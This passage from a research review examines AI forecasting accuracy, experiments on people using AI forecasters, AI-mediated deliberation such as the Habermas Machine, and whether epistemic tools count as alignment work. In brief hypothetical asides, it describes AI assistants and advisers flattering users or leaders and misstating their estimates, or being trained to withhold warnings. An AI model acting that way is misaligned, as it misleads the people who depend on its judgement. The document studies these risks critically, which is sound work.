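Metaculus' comparison avoids the first two problems. Its professionals answer the same questions in the same season as the bots, have three days for each one and can read each other's forecasts and comments. Good Judgment says Metaculus' professionals led the bots "by a large margin", but that margin had almost disappeared by spring 2026. The objection about the choice of questions still applies, because Metaculus' tournaments also use short-term questions with clear answers.

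Good Judgment also complains that AI systems can copy market prices. On market questions, the systems may see the current price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than those prices and that none demonstrably did better. An AI that repeats the market price could match a superforecaster's score without giving anyone new information.

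An AI forecast can help someone who already knows the market price if the AI's errors differ from the market's. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was less accurate than the market, but averaging its forecasts with market prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. A perfect copy of the market would have been less useful, because averaging it with the prices would not have changed them.

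Most people will not use a specialised forecasting system. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind these systems. Most people should therefore soon be able to get forecasts of this quality.

### What people do with an AI forecaster

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on forecasting with an AI's help. Its 991 participants predicted six numbers in November 2023, including the dollar's exchange rate against the rouble and how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster. A second group could consult the same model with instructions to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The comparison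 group had DaVinci-003, a much weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model that would not forecast | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4-Turbo as a superforecaster | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 |

To make the questions comparable, the researchers divided each error by the standard deviation of the comparison group's errors on that question. Both versions of GPT-4-Turbo helped, and across all six questions the one built to give bad, overconfident advice helped at least as much as the better one. This ranking depends on a question about the Bitcoin network's computing power, which some participants seem to have confused with the price of a Bitcoin. The true number was enormous, and the overconfident assistant led people to give much larger numbers, which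 happened to be closer. Without that question, the better assistant helped more, but the researchers decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data.

The overconfident assistant still reduced people's errors by about 29%, although its own forecasts were poor. When the researchers asked it directly, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471% and the number of commercial flights by 46%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the discussion itself made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that many participants had no idea of the right order of magnitude. An answer that is 46% too high would greatly help someone who would otherwise have guessed ten times too many flights. That person would have gained information but would be no better at forecasting the next question alone.

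The results also suggest that bad advice can make a crowd less accurate even when it helps individuals. The researchers measured each group's collective accuracy by scoring its median forecast. Without the Bitcoin question, the collective error was 0.15 in the comparison group, 0.11 with the better assistant and 0.28 with the overconfident one. So the overconfident assistant nearly doubled the crowd's error, although it made individuals more accurate on average. We would expect this if it stopped people from making wild guesses but pushed many of them in the same wrong direction. With the Bitcoin question included, however, the group with the overconfident assistant did best collectively, so Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion.

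Everyone in the experiment had an AI assistant, so the results cannot show how much either assistant helped compared with having none. GPT-4-Turbo is also long out of date and had no internet access. A current model would give much better forecasts, but people might accept its remaining mistakes more readily.

A newer but much smaller study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), suggests that how people use the AI matters a great deal. Ming divided 78 people into 26 teams of three. Fourteen of the teams could use one of four LLMs. Each team considered ten questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and each member gave a separate forecast. Ming then sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

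| Forecaster | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Teams without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| AI users who mostly adopted its answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| AI users who had it check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| AI users who reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four AI models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket prices | – | 0.035 |

The nine people who reasoned back and forth with the AI did better than the best models alone, which scored 0.046, and nearly as well as the market. Those who used the AI to check a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% every time, which scores 0.25. They apparently used it to become more confident in what they already thought.

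Among the AI users, cognitive test scores did not predict accuracy. People who were better at seeing things from another person's perspective made smaller errors, with a correlation of 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. Curiosity and intellectual humility were also associated with smaller errors, but not significantly. The paper's title contrasts these qualities with model benchmarks, the standard tests of an AI's ability. But Ming does not report whether teams with better models made more accurate forecasts, and instead treats people's cognitive test scores as the human equivalent of a benchmark.

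The large differences between the three styles are also uncertain. Nine people could be as few as three teams, and each team drew its own ten questions, so easy questions could explain part of a good score. Ming sorted people after watching them work, so we can't tell whether a style made people more accurate or good forecasters happened to prefer it. Oddly, people who mostly adopted the AI's answers scored 0.104, while the AI alone scored 0.055. Ming calls the study a pilot and is preparing a larger one.

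Ignoring the styles gives a more reliable comparison. Weighted by group size, people with an AI scored about 0.136 on average, barely better than the 0.147 of people without one and far worse than the AI alone. If the questions were about equally hard, the averaging formula implies that an equal mix of each unaided person's forecast and an AI's would have scored 0.101 or better. These teams would probably have gained more from a simple average than from using the AI as they saw fit.

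Research on other kinds of judgement supports having people and AI judge separately. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions. These were mostly about medical images, online reviews and misinformation, though one of the ten datasets involved predicting whether people would be arrested again. The study compared giving people an AI's advice with having a person and an AI judge each case separately and having a second person settle any disagreement. The second method was right 4.45 percentage points more often.

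The difference came from how people handled disagreement with the AI. When the AI was right and the person was wrong, people who saw its advice adopted it 34% of the time, while the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer 47% of the time. The AI was right in most disagreements, so the procedure's gains in the first case outweighed its losses in the second. But it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. A forecaster can get some of the same benefit by writing down a probability before looking at the AI's.

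Ming also tried an AI that withheld its forecasts and asked questions instead. Of the 30 people who used it, 30% reasoned back and forth with it, compared with 21% of those with an ordinary AI. People who would otherwise have copied the answer did no better than people without AI. Users rated their satisfaction at 1 or 2 out of 10, which suggests that people may not choose tools that make them practise.

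### Do published forecasts change beliefs or decisions?

People can benefit from reading an AI's forecast in the news without being skilled at forecasting. But researchers don't seem to have published any experiments in which they show AI forecasts to ordinary readers, officials or intelligence analysts and then measure what those people believe or decide. The closest evidence is about expert forecasters or forecasts made by people.

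In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters saw one another's forecasts and the results of a trial on whether LLMs help people with laboratory work. Most then slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their forecasts of biological risk moved closer together. So forecasters do respond to evidence and to each other, but these were professional forecasters or subject experts, and their agreement does not show that they became more accurate.

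Spiro followed 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, to see whether AI had influenced the crowd's forecasts. The forecasts moved towards those of LLMs, but their general movement towards the truth could explain this. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Spiro estimated, and it covered only the first few months after the launch. The crowd was also far more accurate than the LLMs Spiro tested, so its members had little reason to copy them, though they have more reason now.

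In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, published forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and another company, FutureSearch, beside those of the Metaculus crowd and, for six events, a panel of experts. Readers can see each AI's reasons and check which events have since been decided. The forecasts were made on different days between 16 June and 11 August, so some of the disagreements may only reflect news that came out between those dates. The page records who was right, but it does not measure whether readers learn anything. Bright Line Watch could find out by showing some visitors the forecasts and others only the questions, then asking both groups for their own probabilities.

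Readers may also misunderstand probabilities. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that people tend to hear "80%" as "basically decided". Suppose a forecaster's 80% predictions come true 80% of the time. A reader who believes the number gets an average Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better), and one who treats the event as certain gets 0.20. Both do better than saying 50%, which gets 0.25. But treating the event as certain is worse than saying 50% whenever the forecast is below 75%. For 60% forecasts that come true 60% of the time, it gets 0.40.

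Officials have had access to accurate crowd forecasts for years but have made little use of them. In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovation in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed national security professionals about why American intelligence agencies had not built such forecasts into their reports. The main reasons were bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and lack of knowledge. More accurate forecasts would not remove the first two. The researchers had also considered whether analysts might avoid algorithms they do not fully understand. This could matter more with AI, although an AI can at least write out its reasons.

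Others have reported similar problems. *Forecasting in the Czech public administration* found that officials needed a trusting relationship with the forecasters and a lot of guidance, and that even carefully chosen questions could have no practical use. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters* quotes the superforecaster Michael Story, who said that Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser during the COVID-19 response, had told people that some of the most useful material he received explained how the situation worked and contained no forecasts.

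*Why forecasting fails decision makers* argues that forecasters give precise answers to questions that officials have not asked. AI could help because it can answer thousands of questions cheaply and explain its reasoning. But officials usually want to know what will happen if they choose one policy over another, and AI's accuracy on such questions is much less certain.

### Questions that nobody has tested properly

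Alexander's list of untested question types begins with conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. About a year before Alexander's article appeared in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters. A new test is under way.

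A correct conditional forecast can mislead a government about the effect of its policy. Suppose half of all winters are severe, and a health ministry brings in emergency measures in 80% of severe winters and 20% of mild ones. In both severe and mild winters, the measures reduce the risk of hospitals being overwhelmed by ten percentage points.

| Winter | Risk with emergency measures | Risk without them |
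|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50% | 60% |
| Mild | 10% | 20% |
| All winters in which the ministry makes that choice | 42% | 28% |

An accurate forecast would put the chance that the hospitals are overwhelmed at 42% if the ministry brings in measures and 28% if it does not. These figures make helpful measures look harmful because the ministry mostly acts when the winter is already bad. To decide whether to act, the ministry needs a causal forecast, which compares the two choices in the same winter.

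Causal forecasts are hard to score because nobody can go back and see what would have happened under a different decision. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. An AI that forecasts well in the game might still fail in a real country, but the test should at least show whether it can tell cause from coincidence.

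The last item on the list is the progress of AI itself, which both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated. In summer 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, but it solved one in that time. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, so one miss proves little, but Alexander points to many errors in the same direction. Averaging people's forecasts with an AI's would not have corrected these errors, because both were too low.

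## Does AI-mediated deliberation produce better judgement or only agreement?

AI mediators are good at finding wording that a group can accept, and the people who use them end up somewhat less divided. It is much less clear whether those people end up better informed, because researchers have mostly measured approval and changes of opinion. As with forecasts, people's views can converge without becoming more accurate.

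### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, built mainly by researchers at Google DeepMind. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who studied how free and equal people might reach agreement through argument. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on small groups, usually of five people, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took about 15 minutes:

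1. Each member privately writes an opinion, usually with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. An LLM drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, based on the opinion that person wrote.
4. The machine combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and shows the group the most successful drafts.
5. The members rank these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
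6. Each member privately criticises the winner. The machine uses the criticisms to write new drafts, which the members rank before choosing between the old winner and the new one.

The voting rule compares drafts in pairs, which helps compromises win. Suppose a group of five ranks three drafts. Draft A would lower the voting age for all elections, B would lower it only for local elections, and C would leave it at 18. Two members prefer A, then B, then C. Two prefer C, then B, then A. The fifth prefers B, then A, then C. B is the first choice of only one member, but it wins because it beats both A and C by three votes to two.

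Tessler and colleagues trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model on how participants had ranked statements. Neither was trained to check whether a statement was true. The researchers acknowledge that the machine cannot check facts, and that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement.

### What the experiments found

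The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one of them, a randomly chosen member of each group acted as a human mediator, writing statements to compare with the machine's and earning a large bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals. The comparison tested only first drafts, with no round of criticism and revision. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length.

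A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. They saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the group's opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

Criticism improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They also preferred it to a version the machine had rewritten without seeing the criticisms, so they were not just choosing whatever came last.

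To measure division, the researchers asked people where they stood on each question before and after the session, then calculated:

group agreement = the gap between the percentage who agree and the percentage who disagree

Agreement rose by about eight points on average, on a scale where a group that splits three to two scores 20 and a unanimous group scores 100. When one member of a group of five switches to the majority's side, the score rises by 40 points, so the average gain equals one such switch in every five discussions. In other groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not change. The mediator therefore did more than show people what the others thought. But opinions also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the effect may come from mediation in general and not from AI.

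The researchers also checked whether the machine's statements left out minority opinions, using the wording of each text to place it on a line between the two sides of the question. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29%. In the final statements, written after the criticisms, that weight rose to 36%, slightly more than their share. People's own views, however, tended to move toward the majority, which grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

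Finally, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population used the machine in an online citizens' assembly. Their opinions shifted on five of nine questions. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But every group used the machine, so the assembly cannot show whether people would have changed their views as much by talking to each other or thinking alone. The assembly also left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally include.

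### How a group can agree more and know less

Greater agreement on a question of fact can make people more or less accurate, depending on whether the majority was right at the start. Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether crime has fallen over the past decade, and their errors are independent. They then discuss it, and everyone adopts the majority's answer.

| | Each person starts with a 60% chance of being right | Each person starts with a 40% chance of being right |
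|---|---|---|
| Average group agreement before | 40 | 40 |
| Group agreement after | 100 | 100 |
| Average accuracy before | 60% | 40% |
| Average accuracy after | 68% | 32% |

Agreement rises by the same amount in both cases, so a researcher who measured only agreement could not tell them apart. The second case is plausible because some misconceptions are widely held.

Most of the questions in the experiments were about what the country should do, but the answers often depend on facts. Someone who supports a shorter prison sentence because they believe it reduces reoffending would want to know if they were wrong. Participants could endorse a statement that repeats this belief, and the procedure would not require anyone to check it.

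### Polis maps opinions instead of merging them

Participants in Polis, an online consultation platform, submit short statements and vote on other people's. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements divide the groups and which unite them, rather than trying to write a single statement.

Suppose a town is considering a cycle lane, and the votes reveal two groups. Most of one group agrees that "cars have had too much space for too long", and most of the other disagrees. But 80% of each group agrees that "children should be able to cycle to school safely". Polis would show both results, so the council would learn where a compromise might start and that the main dispute remains. Like the bridging algorithm for crowd notes, this method finds statements that both sides support, but those statements may be false. For example, both groups might wrongly agree that the lane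 would halve traffic.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, distinguish between AI that finds agreement among statements people have written and AI that writes the agreement for them. They see the second kind as riskier because it may replace human deliberation instead of helping it. Polis does the first, but its users cannot reply to one another directly, and their votes do not record their reasons. If one person opposes a cycle lane because of its cost and another because of its route, their votes may look identical.

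### Is it still deliberation if nobody argues?

Supporters of deliberative democracy hold that a collective decision is legitimate because of the reasoning that led to it, not just because enough people prefer it. This requires people to have relevant information and to be open to changing their minds when they hear better arguments (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

Palomo Hernández (2025) argues in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the Habermas Machine fails this test by design. Participants write, criticise and vote in private, so they never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it and never hear an opponent's answer. If their opinions change, it is because they read a text that the machine predicted they would accept. In this account, the machine uses people's preferences as inputs, when the point of deliberation is to question them.

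A second objection is that the machine always produces a group statement, so the process cannot end with people finding that two positions are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández thinks this misreads Habermas, who wanted people to argue as though agreement were possible but did not require them to reach it. For Habermas, any conclusion had to stay open to challenge. In *AI and Deliberation. Moving from Sophisticated Polling to the Order of Discourse*, Reber makes the related complaint that such tools resemble sophisticated surveys more than real deliberation.

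The objection about private participation is strong but somewhat overstated. Participants do encounter other people's reasons, because the drafts combine them, and each round of criticism can add more. They do lose the chance to question the person who holds a view. But privacy also gives shy people as much space as confident ones, and it spares everyone from having to say something unpopular in front of the group.

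The objection about forced agreement depends on what people think they are endorsing. Tessler and colleagues point out that a statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing all of its views. If so, the process can record that a group is still divided, but a high approval rating is weak evidence of a shared position. Palomo Hernández analysed the machine's published design and did not observe people using it, so the article cannot show how participants understood their endorsements.

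### Participation, equality and quality

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) defend AI mediation by comparing it with the alternatives. They start from the political scientist James Fishkin's argument that the democratic goals of participation, equality and deliberation conflict. A referendum includes everyone and counts their votes equally, but does not require anyone to think hard. An online forum is open to all and allows discussion, but the loudest or best-organised people can dominate it. A citizens' assembly gives a few people an equal chance to consider an issue carefully, but leaves everyone else out.

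An AI mediator could ease the conflict because it can read far more opinions than a human can. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) published an earlier version of the essay two months before Palomo Hernández's article appeared, so the essay is not a direct reply, but it accepts part of the criticism. They write that the original design "deliberately bracketed" the quality of people's information, and that private mediation may do little to build trust and empathy.

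As a remedy, they propose an AI "expert on tap" that would answer participants' questions, either from a balanced set of documents that people had checked in advance or by searching the web. It could help people before the group meets, or support a process like Community Notes in which participants add context to one another's claims. The authors warn that such an expert could also steer a group or silence a minority, and they have not tested one with the Habermas Machine.

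Evidence from one-to-one conversations suggests that an AI expert could correct mistaken beliefs, but also that people would believe many of its errors. Those errors would be harder to catch if a whole group shared one expert. If it gave the group ten factual answers, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, there would be a 65% chance of at least one error, and everyone would receive it. In an ordinary discussion, when one member makes a mistake, another may know enough to correct it.

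Larger groups create another problem. The experiments involved groups of about five, and Tessler and colleagues worry that a statement written to win the approval of thousands might be short and bland, such as a promise to make the health service fair and affordable. They suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 groups of ten, each with its own statement. The machine would combine the statements of ten groups at a time, then combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the text at every stage. However, a view held by one person in ten would be a small minority in most of the groups, so it could easily be lost in the first stage. Enríquez and colleagues cite research showing that LLM summaries systematically underrepresent minority views. That makes it less safe to assume that the Habermas Machine would give those views extra weight, as it did in small groups.

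In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence on blandness from a public platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. They compared ten ways of writing a consensus statement and had two LLMs judge the results. Asking an LLM to be specific produced the statements that a policymaker could most easily act on. Both judges found these less representative of the participants than the statements that won the platform's own vote, but they disagreed about how much less. One judge preferred the specific statement to a standard LLM summary in 26% of clear-cut comparisons, and preferred the voted statement to that summary in 62%. For the other judge, the figures were 87% and 93%. The trade-off could therefore be severe or slight, and no people rated the statements.

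The same platform shows how agreement can come from the AI itself. Opinions that agents wrote without asking their users about the topic were more alike than those based on an interview about it, although only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same four words. Users could correct what their agents had said, but only 8 of 91 ever did.

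### Do chatbots change minds as deliberation does?

Another way to judge an AI's influence is to compare it with a form of deliberation that people already respect. In a deliberative poll, which Fishkin developed, researchers survey a representative sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again.

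Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They asked 4,088 Americans for their views on some of these proposals before and after a conversation with one of six LLMs, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. A quarter of the participants, the comparison group, talked about travel instead of the proposals.

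The proposals that gained the most support in the polls also tended to gain the most after conversations about them. People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern, so the subject of the conversation mattered. The six models had similar effects. The association is encouraging, but opinions may still have changed by different amounts in the polls and the conversations, and even in opposite directions on some proposals.

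The main difference was in polarisation. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls. After the chatbot conversations, it grew by 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no change. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, though they did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that people talking to a chatbot don't meet anyone from the other party. The difference could also arise because the polls lasted much longer than the chats, which averaged ten minutes, or because the polls took place years earlier with different people.

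### Are deliberative polls the right standard?

The best argument for using deliberative polls is that people can agree on a fair procedure even when they disagree about the right answer. They can accept that balanced information, discussion and questions to experts are a reasonable way for opinions to change without first deciding whether, for example, support for nuclear power should rise.

Hewitt and colleagues raise several doubts about their own standard. Someone has to choose the briefing materials, and no choice is completely neutral. The facts may have changed since the poll, which is why the researchers left out immigration. The method also comes from Western liberal democracy and may not suit other traditions. And a chatbot might sometimes give people better information than the poll did, so a different result would unfairly count against the chatbot.

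A more basic problem is that a chatbot can match the result of a deliberative poll for a bad reason. Suppose participants in a poll learn that a heating subsidy would cost less than they had thought, and support for it rises by half a point. A chatbot that falsely told people the subsidy would cost nothing could produce the same rise. Because the comparison measures how far opinions moved and not what people learned, the chatbot would look as good as the poll.

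A smaller partisan gap has the same weakness. If one party's supporters are right about the cost of the subsidy and the other's are wrong, the gap closes when the second group corrects its mistake. But it also closes when both groups settle on a figure halfway between, which makes the first group less accurate.

Of the 65 proposals, 34 were about how chatbots should behave, such as whether they should use a person's past conversations to personalise their answers. The companies behind the models have an interest in some of those questions, so researchers who compare AI with deliberative polls should look at such topics separately and check for shifts that would benefit the developer.

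Deliberative polls are respected partly because of evidence that participants learn facts as well as change their opinions. *DeliberationBench* measured only opinions. Researchers can also measure learning from a chatbot directly, as the AISI trials did by testing belief in true and false political claims. Using both measures with the same people would show whether those whose opinions moved in the same direction as the polls had also learned something.

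### Using AI to prepare people for discussion

AI can also help people prepare for a discussion that they then hold among themselves, which avoids the complaint that nobody exchanges reasons. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reported an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. The groups discussed Medicaid work requirements, federal funding for public broadcasting or live facial recognition by the police.

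Before the discussion, some people spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew and how an opponent might reason. The chatbot was told not to push them towards a view. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

An LLM then scored every relevant message for qualities such as how well people justified their views and how they treated counterarguments. Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, a small to moderate effect. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The chatbot helped only in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

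This is one of the few experiments to measure the quality of people's arguments, but the same AI model, Gemma 4, both guided the reflection and scored the messages. Participants may have picked up a way of writing that the model happens to reward. The researchers compared its scores with another model's and had people check 108 messages, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. The scores also measure how people argued, not whether their claims were true, so an argument that rests on a false statistic could still score well.

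Opinions within the groups also moved closer together during the discussion. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the two most extreme members shrank by 0.56 points after AI-guided reflection, 0.45 after writing alone and 0.37 after the video. Li and colleagues call the effect strongest in the AI groups, but they report only a separate test for each condition, not a test of the differences between conditions, so the ranking could be due to chance. The overall direction of opinion change and the amount by which individuals changed their minds were similar in all three conditions. The chatbot therefore does not seem to have pushed people towards one side, although it did lead more of them to reconsider before the discussion began.

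People who had used the chatbot also said they understood their opponents' reasons slightly better, though this advantage had largely faded by the end. These self-ratings are a poor substitute for a test of knowledge. People who reflected alone rated their understanding of the policy lower than the video group did, perhaps because they had noticed how little they knew. If so, their lower ratings reflect an improvement in judgement.

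Enríquez and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Enríquez but report no new one. In that experiment, an LLM asked people to explain the arguments for their position and added no information. People became less extreme, apparently because they got better at seeing other perspectives and not because their arguments improved. More moderate beliefs can make political life easier, but they are not necessarily more accurate. Enríquez and colleagues also warn that an AI could produce agreement without the "civic learning" that makes agreement valuable.

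### Knowledge and real decisions

None of these experiments tested whether an AI mediator or guided reflection left people knowing more about the issue. Researchers could test this by having groups discuss both policy questions and questions with known answers, some with an AI mediator, some with a mediator and an AI expert, and some without AI. Everyone would take a factual quiz before and after. If agreement rose only when knowledge did, that would be good evidence that the tools improve judgement. If agreement rose just as much in groups that learned nothing, the approval ratings would deserve less weight.

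There also seems to be no documented case of a government changing a decision because of an AI mediator's statement. When Palomo Hernández wrote about the Habermas Machine in 2025, only its designers had used it, in their own experiments. Deliberation without AI has changed policy, and Tessler and colleagues give the example of public consultations in the United States that led to a new system for allocating donated kidneys. Patients and experts helped decide how to balance ten factors, including difficult questions of fairness, and doctors and patient groups widely praised the new system. But the process took 20 years, and an AI mediator that drafts a statement in seconds would have shortened only part of it.

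## Should building these tools count as alignment work?

Some of the money for epistemic tools comes from donors who want to prevent disasters caused by advanced AI. Most of these tools fall outside the narrow sense of "alignment", which concerns what an AI system is trying to do, though broader senses would include some of them. Whichever definition is used, a donor still has to decide whether the money and talent would do more good in technical safety research. The case for the tools is plausible, but nobody has tested the steps that connect them to better decisions about AI. The strongest candidates for funding are experiments on how people can judge an AI that may be wrong, because technical researchers need those anyway.

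### What "alignment" means

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants, even if it makes mistakes. Suppose someone asks an assistant how likely a bill is to pass, and it honestly estimates 70% when a better forecaster would have said 40%. The assistant is aligned, and improving its forecasts would not be alignment work. If it had estimated 40% but said 70% to please the user, it would probably be misaligned. By this definition, research on chatbot flattery is alignment work, but building a more accurate AI note writer or an online citizens' assembly is not. Christiano has no strong view on which word to use, but wants some term that separates this problem from others, such as working out what humans want.

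In *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky uses "alignment" for the whole problem of developing advanced AI so that running it produces good outcomes in the real world. Others use the word more broadly, for anything that makes the arrival of advanced AI go well. That broader definition would include a tool that helped a parliament understand AI, but it would also include a good textbook on the subject.

Christiano has also described alignment more broadly, as building AI systems that robustly advance human interests, in a call for funding proposals titled *AI alignment topics*. But the call's selection criteria also included "differential progress", meaning work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general, and a bearing on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). These criteria identify useful proposals better than any definition does, and donors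 can apply them to epistemic tools as well.

### From better tools to lower risk

The case for spending safety money on these tools starts from the idea that hardly anyone wants a catastrophe. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) attributes most of the risk of an AI takeover to "unforced errors", because very few powerful people want a takeover but many underestimate the danger. The essay's author would more than halve their estimate of that risk if they expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it.

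*'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* goes further and suggests that improving society's reasoning and coordination may deserve higher priority than technical alignment. A society that was good enough at both could put off building dangerous AI for as long as it needed to.

Other supporters hope that AI advisers with sound judgement might recognise that letting AI rapidly design its own successors was too dangerous, and warn leaders against it. If rival companies and governments all got the same warning, they might agree to stop. But developers could train the advisers not to give the warning, or the advisers could tell leaders what they wanted to hear. And if only the more cautious companies and governments listened, the others would carry on and gain a lead.

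These arguments all rely on roughly the same chain:

| Link | Evidence so far | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Tools become more accurate | Strong for short-term forecasts, fairly good for fact-checks | Score the tools on new questions |
| The right people use them | Many people see crowd notes, but few discuss politics with chatbots, and officials have made little use of crowd forecasts | Count users among voters, officials and AI company staff |
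| Users judge better | They do while using an accurate tool, but there is little sign of lasting skill and almost no evidence about officials | Give the tool to a random half of a group of policy advisers, then test everyone |
| Better judgement leads to better decisions about AI | None | Have the same advisers decide a realistic case, such as whether a company may release a risky model |
| Better decisions lower the risk | Disputed, because experts disagree about which policies would help | No direct test, though forecasters could estimate the risk under each policy |

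Because the effects multiply, one weak effect can make the total benefit small even if the others are strong. Suppose that the risk of a takeover is 10% and that well-calibrated beliefs would halve it. A tool reaches a fifth of the people whose decisions matter and closes a tenth of the gap between their beliefs and well-calibrated ones, and half of that improvement carries through into their decisions. The tool then achieves 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%, of the possible reduction, which lowers the risk from 10% to 9.95%. That could still be excellent value for a cheap project. Reaching twice as many decision-makers would double the benefit, but making the tool more accurate would add nothing if its users learned no more from it.

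It therefore matters who a tool is for. In the October 2025 talk *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, the chief executive of Elicit, which makes an AI tool for searching scientific literature, distinguishes "raising the floor" from "raising the ceiling". Raising the floor means helping everyone reason better, as crowd notes might. Raising the ceiling means helping people understand the world better than anyone does now, for instance by mapping thousands of ways a crisis could unfold. Tools for everyone would influence AI policy slowly, through elections and public pressure. A planning tool might need to reach only a few hundred people in governments and AI companies, and Forethought especially wants those people to be well informed. The talk suggests that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might follow human-level AI within 6 to 12 months. If so, only the route through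 those few hundred people would be quick enough. The talk also suggests that getting the tools adopted may be the most important task, ahead of building them.

Some readers of the societal uplift essay doubted that better tools would have the hoped-for effect. One pointed out that in 1980 the internet would have sounded like an even greater aid to coordination than today's LLMs, yet it made things both better and worse. A supporter replied that AI may be easier to steer because a few companies control it, and that the leaders of those companies worry more about causing a catastrophe than the heads of social media companies do about causing harm. Another reader imagined several factions that were peaceful and clear-headed internally but bitterly hostile to one another, with each wrong about something crucial.

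Better reasoning would also leave real conflicts of interest unresolved, as the essay admits. Someone with a dying parent might accept a serious risk from AI to get faster medical research, and no fact-check would show that they were mistaken.

### A note writer that safety donors paid for

Grants helped produce the first AI-written note to appear on X. In *World's First AI Community Note*, Young thanks two funders and doubts that the work would have happened without them. One was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives money to AI safety. The other was the Future of Life Foundation, which got much of its funding from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

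The bot combined existing models. When enough users asked for a note on a post, an LLM from Perplexity searched the web and summarised what it found. Claude Sonnet 4 then drafted a note, checked that the linked page supported it, and dropped notes on jokes or trivial errors. Within three weeks, the notes had more than 700,000 views. Young still called the bot mediocre, and X was sending it only a very small fraction of the eligible posts.

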